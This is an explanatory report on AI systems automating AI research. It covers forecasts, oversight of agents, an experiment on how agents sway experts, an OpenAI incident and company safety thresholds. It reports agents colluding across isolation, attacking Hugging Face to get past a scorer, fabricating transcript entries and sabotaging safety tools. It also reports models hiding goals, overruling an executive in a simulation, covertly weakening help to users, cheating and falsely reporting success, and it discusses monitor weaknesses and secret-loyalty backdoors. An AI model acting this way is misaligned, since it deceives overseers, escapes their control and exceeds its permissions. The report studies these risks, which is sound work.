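Kokotajlo's reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. The post predicted that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it called 2026 the age of the AI assistant. But *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the post's political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Those failures matter for the dates above because a government or a company could decide to slow down.

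Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August 2026 the group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario correctly predicted that early 2026 would be about automated coding, and was roughly right that Chinese models would trail by around six months. It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group considers public attention to AI the scenario's biggest miss.

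The group reads METR's report as showing that, by November, the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by more than a hundredfold. Whether the scenario was too fast or too slow therefore depends on the measure.

The scenario's dates were also earlier than some of its authors expected. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo later moved his forecast for an automated coder to late 2029, then back to mid-2028 in April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Such shifts are reasonable when the evidence changes, but they suggest the November dates could move a lot again.

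Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been decent arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In the Redwood Research post on easily checked tasks, Greenblatt acknowledged having expected horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times METR's, when they turned out to be about 20 times.

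Few long-range forecasts have resolved, so nobody has much of a track record on full automation. Anthropic's prominent forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is about to resolve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that happening at around 6%.

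## Can people still oversee research done by AI?

People at the leading AI companies still set the research directions and approve the biggest decisions, but AI systems now do most of the checking in between. Dedicated safety reviewers read only a tiny fraction of what agents do. In a recent trial, experts who worked with an agent usually adopted its view on questions with more than one good answer, and few mentioned this afterwards. AI could also do much of the safety research, but the results are unusually hard to check.

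### Work, review and decisions

In their November 2026 report for Apollo Research, Pistillo and colleagues describe three things that companies are delegating to agents. The first is the work itself, such as writing code, preparing data and scoring a new model's answers during training. The second is reviewing that work for quality and for signs of harmful behaviour. The third is making decisions, such as choosing research questions and approving expensive or risky steps.

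Companies have delegated most of the work to AI but few of the decisions. For example, senior staff still decide whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to delegate more decisions, because the steps left to people become the bottleneck once agents do everything else, and a company that keeps people in those steps may fall behind its rivals. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

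AI systems already do most of the reviewing of AI agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the AI companies. Their estimate for Anthropic is based on the company's own figures. Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's actions) a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50 of them.

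```
transcripts per week  = 100,000 ÷ 0.002  to  100,000 ÷ 0.001
                      = 50 million       to  100 million

share people review   = 50 ÷ 50 million  to  50 ÷ 100 million
                      = 0.0001%          to  0.00005%
```

That is one in every one to two million transcripts on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. They infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding transcripts reached a person. The headline figure is therefore the top of OpenAI's range and about a hundred times the highest estimate for Anthropic.

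### What the percentage leaves out

The 0.01% estimate covers only dedicated safety review. The report's summary omits that qualifier, which makes it sound as if nobody looks at the other 99.99%, but engineers usually look at the work they request from an agent. Anthropic's agents spend most of their session time waiting for people, and Business Today reports that they wait for instructions, decisions, feedback and approvals. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) treats this kind of steering as one of three main oversight practices, alongside monitoring agents in real time and auditing their work afterwards, but the 0.01% estimate excludes nearly all steering.

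Everyday supervision has limits too. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's study of its own workforce estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic has also acknowledged that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. A Drexel University professor quoted in the same article says that if an AI works reliably for months, staff learn that checking rarely changes anything. An engineer who checks whether code runs also may not be looking for sabotage.

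Safety review could still work when people read only a low percentage of transcripts. Reading 50 might be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the 50 most worrying. The companies have published little evidence on whether their review processes are that reliable. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. US airport security already tests its screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. The number of missed flaws would be a much better measure of safety review than the share of transcripts that people read.

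Overseers also need to act quickly. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Many alerts at once would be harder to handle. If 5,000 alerts all needed human review, clearing them at 50 transcripts a week would take almost two years, though a company would presumably find more reviewers in an emergency.

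### The 86% trial

People usually assume that experts who delegate to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The company tested this assumption in a randomised trial, described in full in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

The participants were analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. Fifty worked with Claude Code, and another 11 chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Each participant had to judge whether a fictional farm advice programme worked and recommend whether to expand it or end it. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include. Each choice had two defensible answers.

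A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each of the four choices and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that answer, without distorting the data, and had to back down if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed.

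The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. That gap could be due to chance. But the recommendation is based on numbers that depend on the analytical choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the decisions to expand or end the programme using only the coin flips for the four choices. Always guessing the more common decision would have been right 61% of the time.

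When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. So asking staff isn't enough for a company to tell whether they are using independent judgement.

According to UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases*, the trial had only one task, and the researchers had deliberately set the agents to favour an option. Both answers were also reasonable, so the analysts risked little by following the agent, and the result doesn't show that experts would approve a bad proposal. But it suggests that a model with a consistent bias could settle many of the close calls in a research project, even if a person approved each one.

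### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about what they call a "misalignment cycle". It would go like this:

1. A company trains a model that has goals nobody intended, and its tests miss them.
2. The company puts agents running that model to work on the next model.
3. The agents tamper with the next model's training or weaken the tests it has to pass.
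4. The next model ends up with the same fault, and the company starts using it.
5. Because the new model is more capable, it hides the fault better and has more influence over its own successor.

Experiments provide evidence that AI models can develop unintended goals and that tests can miss them. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports on a 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. Anthropic later trained another model to be misaligned, and standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from the company's ordinary models. AI agents already routinely work on their successors.

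The evidence of tampering comes mainly from simulations. In Anthropic's case studies, agents covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts in ways that would affect what happened later. In one scenario, Claude overruled a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026). Aengus Lynch, who led the research, said that even if the motives were ethical, "this is clearly an example of AI out of control". The simulations show that models can tamper and sometimes do, but not how often they would do so in a company's real research.

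The inheritance is still conjecture. Pistillo and colleagues say that misaligned agents could plausibly corrupt a successor, but they cite no case of this happening. The agents' influence would have to survive a training process that many other agents and people also shape. A model that cheats only to raise its own score would not obviously try to shape its successor's goals. However, agents could pass on a tendency to cheat unintentionally. If they write the exercises and grade the answers for the next model, they might reward it for cheating too.

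Models are getting more capable with each generation. No one knows whether a fault would grow along with their abilities or become easier to notice as its effects got larger. Anthropic has warned that misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors".

### The Hugging Face incident

The leading real case of agents crossing limits during a company's own testing happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark that required each agent to break into test software and bring back a code as proof. Some tasks had been made impossible by mistake.

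The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On 11 July, they began an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 agents took part. The activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended the next day. METR does not know why so many ended at once.

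The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark scored them, not to steal the answers. Agents had already worked out how to produce the right codes, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a code by cheating. They attacked another company to get past this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

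This motive is much narrower than a plan to take over a company's research, but the agents' behaviour still matters for oversight. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Agents had created false entries, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Safety monitors and human reviewers depend on such transcripts. At least one agent decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part, according to an excerpt on LessWrong's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

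METR's conclusion about motive rests largely on the agents' written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute expects the foundations of current oversight, including this written reasoning, to erode before newer methods are mature enough to replace them. If that happens, the next incident may be harder to explain. METR's evidence was also incomplete, and so extensive that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

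OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report describes every cut that was important to its conclusions. One LessWrong commenter called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to be as independent as those who investigate plane crashes. METR has since said that a fuller investigation would need to let investigators run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

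OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the incident to an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the report says staff should either quickly dismiss an alert as a false alarm or pause the agents within 30 minutes. They also say that OpenAI monitors most, but not all, of the settings where it uses its frontier models.

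Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so testing agents one at a time may miss some misalignment. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

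### Could AI do the safety research?

The abilities that make agents hard to supervise could also help with safety. In the weak-to-strong experiment, Anthropic's agents beat human researchers on an open safety problem. A company could have thousands of such agents work on ways to train, test and monitor its models.

Supporters of this plan want to proceed in stages. People first confirm that today's agents are not scheming, or secretly pursuing their own goals. Those agents then help align and test a slightly more capable generation, which does the same for the next. As long as each step is small, the agents should be able to handle the next problem. Each trustworthy generation would help produce another, which is the reverse of the misalignment cycle.

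In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating experimental safety work than conceptual work. People can check the experimental work much as they check other science, but there is often no experiment to settle a conceptual argument. Agents might do a great deal of the experimental work first and use it to make the conceptual work safer to delegate.

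Four researchers at the AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. They fear that agents would produce a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe.

Their main reason is that safety is harder to measure than capability. A team that wants a more capable model can train it, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. A safety team wants to know what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause serious harm, but can't safely give it that chance. The team has to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the model in question. Experts can disagree about these judgements, or all be wrong in the same way.

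Other sciences correct this kind of error over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", and they gave up the idea after new experiments and a better theory. A wrong belief about a model's safety, however, might be discovered only after a company had deployed the model and it had done damage.

Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose a company runs ten tests, each of which misses a misaligned model half of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. But if there is also a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would miss any misaligned model, the chance rises to about 10%, even though the company sees the same ten passes. Agents that are copies of one model are especially likely to share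 assumptions.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI's mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Some will be mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for; an agent might, for instance, give a test file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested for scheming. Agents also produce far more work than people can read carefully. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but this may change as the tasks get harder to check.

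This argument is strong against letting agents decide whether a new model is safe, but weaker against automating safety research in general, because some of that research has a clear score. For example, a team can plant sabotage in agents' work and count how often a new monitor catches it. Nobody has yet shown that AI-written safety research contains more undetected errors than human research, which relies on the same imperfect measurements.

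Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train agents to make judgements that people can't check well. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. To know whether it has, researchers would need to understand much better how models generalise, an approach the paper credits to Carlsmith. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate and asking a person to judge a single disputed point. But some of the smaller questions may still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers that depend on one another. The paper suggests testing such methods on finished research projects too recent for the agents to have seen, so that only the researchers know the right answer.

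### Which kind of research speeds up more

If AI sped up safety and capability research equally, companies would build systems with dangerous abilities sooner, but would have done the same amount of safety research by then. AI may well speed up capability research more, because capability results are easier to check.

Suppose that, without AI's help, a company needs 24 months to build its next model and another team needs just as long to work out how to control it. If AI makes building the model four times faster but the safety work only one and a half times faster, the model is ready after 6 months and the safety work after 16. The company then has to either wait 10 months while its competitors continue, or use a model it doesn't yet know how to control.

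An AI company could give safety research more agents and chips. Anthropic presumably has room to do so, since safety work gets only a small share of its research compute. Extra agents would help with experiments that software can score. But people would still have to check the other results, and by Amdahl's law this checking would limit the overall pace unless the company also found a trustworthy way to speed it up.

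## What would faster progress do to the economy and the balance of power?

So far, faster AI research has had modest effects, mostly inside AI companies and mathematics departments. Anthropic hires a smaller share of junior staff than it used to, and mathematicians are arguing over credit for AI-assisted proofs. The effects that excite or worry people most are still projections. They include a century of scientific progress in ten years and a ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

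### Research jobs

*How Employment is Changing at Anthropic*, the company's study of its own workforce and the source of the earlier figures on agents' working hours, came out on 16 October 2026. Two Anthropic economists wrote it with a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. They found that the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in January 2025 to 9% in June 2026. The junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an April survey of the company's managers, about one in three in machine learning and one in five in software engineering said AI had led them to hire fewer people.

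These are shares of a workforce that tripled in a year. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce in roughly the same period, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, so the number of technical staff grew about 2.75-fold. Even with the smaller junior share, Anthropic probably employs more junior technical people than it did a year earlier. But TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* reports that the company has hired fewer people per dollar of revenue than an earlier generation of large tech companies.

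Code changes per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, while deals per salesperson rose 1.7-fold and hires per recruiter 1.4-fold. The economists also followed 192 engineers who took up coding agents and 74 who didn't. The first group's output of code rose sharply, and AI-written code was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reversed later. But engineers who choose to use agents may already be more productive or have bigger projects. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, raises a similar problem with the hiring figures. Anthropic adopted AI while it was growing fast and reorganising, so the study can't show that AI alone caused the fall in junior hiring, or that other employers will follow.

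Jack Clark's explanation, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, is that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and now Claude does that work. This fits the evidence that AI is much better at running experiments than at choosing them. But people usually acquire research taste by doing junior work beside someone who has it, so a company that skips junior hires today may run short of experienced researchers in ten years, unless AI has developed it by then. Some engineers in a December 2025 Anthropic study already reported less mentoring, because junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude.

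Outside AI companies, the evidence is weaker. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of early-career software developers has declined since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, while employment of older developers held steady or grew, according to a summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Coding agents can't explain the first years of that decline, because companies only began to use them widely in 2025. Anthropic's analysis of US data found that people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an occupation highly exposed to AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic: AI hasn’t caused job losses yet, but hiring is slowing*. That result was only marginally significant, and unemployment in those occupations had not clearly risen.

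Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) cites economists' models whose projections for the whole economy range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. A wage collapse would require AI to replace human labour generally, which is a much bigger step than replacing a junior programmer.

### Credit and understanding in mathematics

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had published results on similar equations, also obtained with AI's help. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had begun working on the problem after news of their research spread, and had copied an unusual approach that took them months to develop. OpenAI denied having had access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race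 is threat to field*.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve important open problems, but objected to AI companies using those problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. A famous problem is valuable because solving it has usually required a new idea, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. AI companies can solve more problems without any of this happening.

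The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports practical complaints from 25 Fields medallists in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026). Companies have rushed out some solutions without writing them up properly, identifying the new ideas or citing earlier work, which has led to disputes over attribution and plagiarism. Teachers set problems so that students develop research skills by struggling with them, and the medallists worry that instant answers remove that struggle.

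A journal referee checks whether a proof is correct, whether it credits the right people and whether it contains an idea worth knowing. Proof checkers such as Lean can check correctness far more reliably than a person can. The other two checks still need expert readers, and AI can produce proofs much faster than experts can read them.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but not every mathematician agrees. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It is a good precedent, but people wrote that proof over decades, so a community of specialists developed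 along with it. When AI writes a proof of similar length in a few weeks, specialists have to learn it from scratch.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had raised related concerns in June 2026. According to the University of Edinburgh, it asks commercial users of AI to meet the standards expected of academic research. Meeting those standards would address most of the complaints about citation, but not the loss of training for students.

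### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case for enormous benefits. It argues that once AI matches human researchers, it will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, companies were increasing the number of chips they used to run AI models roughly 2.5-fold a year, and each chip could do about ten times as much work of a given quality as a year before. Together, these trends multiply AI labour by about 25 a year. This makes little difference at first, because AI does so little of the total research. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total suddenly starts growing at something like the AI rate.

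The paper estimates that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold in a decade to produce a century's worth of progress, given that some work is duplicated and ideas get harder to find. It raises this figure to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort today | 1.04 times | 1.5 times |
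| Needed for a century in a decade | 1.9 times | 600 times |
| Needed after allowing for experiments and equipment | 2.5 times | 10,000 times |
| AI research effort, cautious scenario | 5 times | 10 million times |
| AI research effort, aggressive scenario | 25 times | 100 trillion times |

The cautious scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI progress doesn't speed up further AI progress. Even this scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of a thousand, so the conclusion holds without an intelligence explosion. It still depends on AI matching human researchers, which the paper forecasts within two decades.

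The weakest step is the allowance for experiments, which multiplies the research effort needed by ten. This assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratory work. If it can't, as in the pessimistic case for chips described earlier, progress would level off no matter how many AI researchers there were. The paper argues that AI could plan experiments with extreme care, reanalyse old data and use simulations. It also argues that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. That may be true, but most people hoping for a century of progress would be disappointed if it didn't include medicine.

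AI could suggest better drugs and recruit patients for trials faster, but Anthropic notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Factories also take time to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that people will build the first capable robots, so growth would start fairly gradually. After that, robots could make more robots and factories, and industrial output might double every few years or even months.

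Institutions may be the hardest thing to speed up. If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers could help with such decisions, but elections and court cases would still run on their old schedules while the technology they deal with changed ten times faster.

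### How a company's lead could grow

Companies that make AI models can use them to improve the next ones, so a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in other industries. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described part of the mechanism to investors in a November 2026 video that Simon Willison transcribed (Willison (2026), in *4 posts tagged “recursive-self-improvement”*). A "compute multiplier" is a method that gets more out of the same chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a company can train the same model with a quarter of the compute. Brown said that these multipliers stack, that rivals find them hard to replicate, and that Claude will eventually discover them by itself. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, so it had good reason to describe its lead as durable.

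Hyperdimensional quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a leading company's methods become about four times as efficient each year when people do the research. Suppose two companies have equally many chips and one is six months ahead. At Amodei's rate, that lead is equivalent to having twice as much compute. If AI doubles the pace at both companies, efficiency rises 16-fold a year, and the same six-month lead is equivalent to having four times as much compute. If only the leader speeds up, its advantage grows from twofold to eightfold after one year and 32-fold after two.

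In practice, a lead is harder to keep than this, because staff take ideas with them when they change employers and followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Google DeepMind, for example, has recently caught up considerably without access to Anthropic's best internal models.

Unreleased models widen a developer's lead, because rivals can't use them for research or learn from their answers. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. The public first got a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with limits on its use for work towards frontier AI. The safety document published with Fable 5 said that the model would give less effective help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologised and kept the limits, but it now tells users when a flagged request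 goes to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group Fast.ai, called this the opposite of the safe path. In a passage Willison quotes in full, Howard argues that a leading company that wants AI to slow down should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He says Anthropic does the reverse, which moves the frontier forward and increases the imbalance of power. Howard himself doesn't want a slowdown and would rather spread the technology as widely as possible.

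Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Howard directly. Its June report on recursive self-improvement says that a pause by one company would change who leads but achieve much less than a joint pause, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic defended the limits on Fable 5 by telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*) that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing systems and that it doesn't want to help foreign adversaries.

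The frontier could still move under this proposal, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to overtake it, so Howard is wrong that the frontier would stand still "by definition". But the proposal would narrow the gap between companies, and Anthropic did not address that part of the objection in its reply. An Economist article republished by Mint suggests that any market leader would want its competitors to stop catching up. The article judges Anthropic's leaders sincere, but even if they are, the company could still end up with a great deal of power.

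### A small group with a large workforce

Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or switch sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could remove this check if automated armies and bureaucracies obeyed one person completely. The leaders of an AI company face a similar check today because they need thousands of skilled staff, any of whom can object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI did all the research, a handful of people could direct the equivalent of millions of researchers without persuading any of them.

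Those few people might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help them. The paper lists backdoors and instructions inserted by insiders among the ways someone could seize an AI-controlled military. Automated research would make a secret loyalty harder to remove, because the model could pass it on to the successor it builds. The danger is still hypothetical, but existing tests may not catch it. Anthropic's standard tests failed to pick out a model that the company had made misaligned on purpose.

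Governments still have to bargain with AI companies. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the US Department of War full access to Claude, objecting to contract language that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which limited defence contractors' use of its products, and by June the dispute was heading for a federal court. Anthropic could refuse because it controlled something the government wanted, but a government with its own loyal AI researchers wouldn't need a company's agreement.

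One protection is to have several groups hold powerful AI. The Forethought paper recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier models available to many parties. This supports Howard's case for access, but wide access also makes it easier for a hostile government or a terrorist group to get the models.

### The United States and China

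Anthropic says the United States and its allies have an edge in frontier chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. Automated research would make that edge more valuable, because automated researchers run on chips and need more chips for their experiments. A country with ten times as many chips could run about ten times as many researchers, each with the same computing power for experiments. With λ = 0.6, the value used in the earlier growth example, its research would go about four times as fast. Spies could steal its models and training methods, but a rival would still need the chips to run as many researchers.

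AI might also weaken the chip advantage by making other hardware easier to use. Brown told investors that moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, but Mythos got it running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. A Chinese company with a comparable model could do the same for Chinese chips. Anthropic said it limited Fable 5 partly because it doesn't want Claude to optimise chips developed by adversaries. The Next Web (2026) describes the limits as an attempt to keep out China's AI labs, but notes that the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side.

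Faster progress would also make a small lead matter more. Chinese models trailed American ones by around six months in early 2026, and if AI doubled the pace of progress in both countries, a six-month lead would mean a much larger gap in capability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a country that sees its rival pulling ahead might go to war while it still has a chance of winning. The trailing country could also overtake the leader later. If robots start building factories, a country's growth will depend on how much of its output it reinvests and how quickly it allows construction. According to the paper, authoritarian states may be more willing to save heavily and ignore environmental rules.

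## What must companies disclose, and when must they act?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose about automated research and when to act on it. California and the European Union require reports on severe risks, including some risks from models used only internally, but companies set their own thresholds for automated research. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Meeting it commits the company to more security, monitoring and reporting, but not to a pause.

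### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, there are two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

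- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

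Doubling here means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A company moving at double speed would therefore make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

Anthropic has often changed its policy's threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two in March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold again in April and July.

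The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose easy ideas are running out, so that progress would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI restores the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but the trend might be unchanged. This rule makes sense for a threshold meant to catch the start of a runaway process, but it also means that AI could become responsible for half of all progress without the threshold being met.

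In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that companies will change a threshold once a model that seems harmless crosses it. That worry doesn't fit this case very well, because although the July revision made the threshold harder to cross, Anthropic still declared it met four months later.

### What crossing it sets off

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful companies stopped development, careless ones would set the pace. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

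Anthropic's own plans at the threshold include ambitious security research projects and what it calls an "eyes on everything" state. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. Anthropic also plans to test Claude's behaviour systematically, and wants its internal testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined.

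The recommendations for the industry are much stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat its own safety evidence with suspicion, since AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

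A delay is mandatory only in certain competitive situations. For example, if Anthropic has or is about to have a model that crosses the threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay development as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Because OpenAI is close behind, this clause seems unlikely to apply.

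Outside review may be the most useful consequence. When a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the conclusions, at least one independent reviewer must get a version redacted only for legal reasons. The reviewer must not reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish any criticism, including of the redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's board, must approve the reviewer.

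GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the regular risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It prefers honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company won't keep, but warns that other companies could use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's original framework of December 2023 included self-improvement in a broader category called model autonomy. The April 2025 version made it a separate category. The table compares that version with Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

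| Threshold | What has to happen | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
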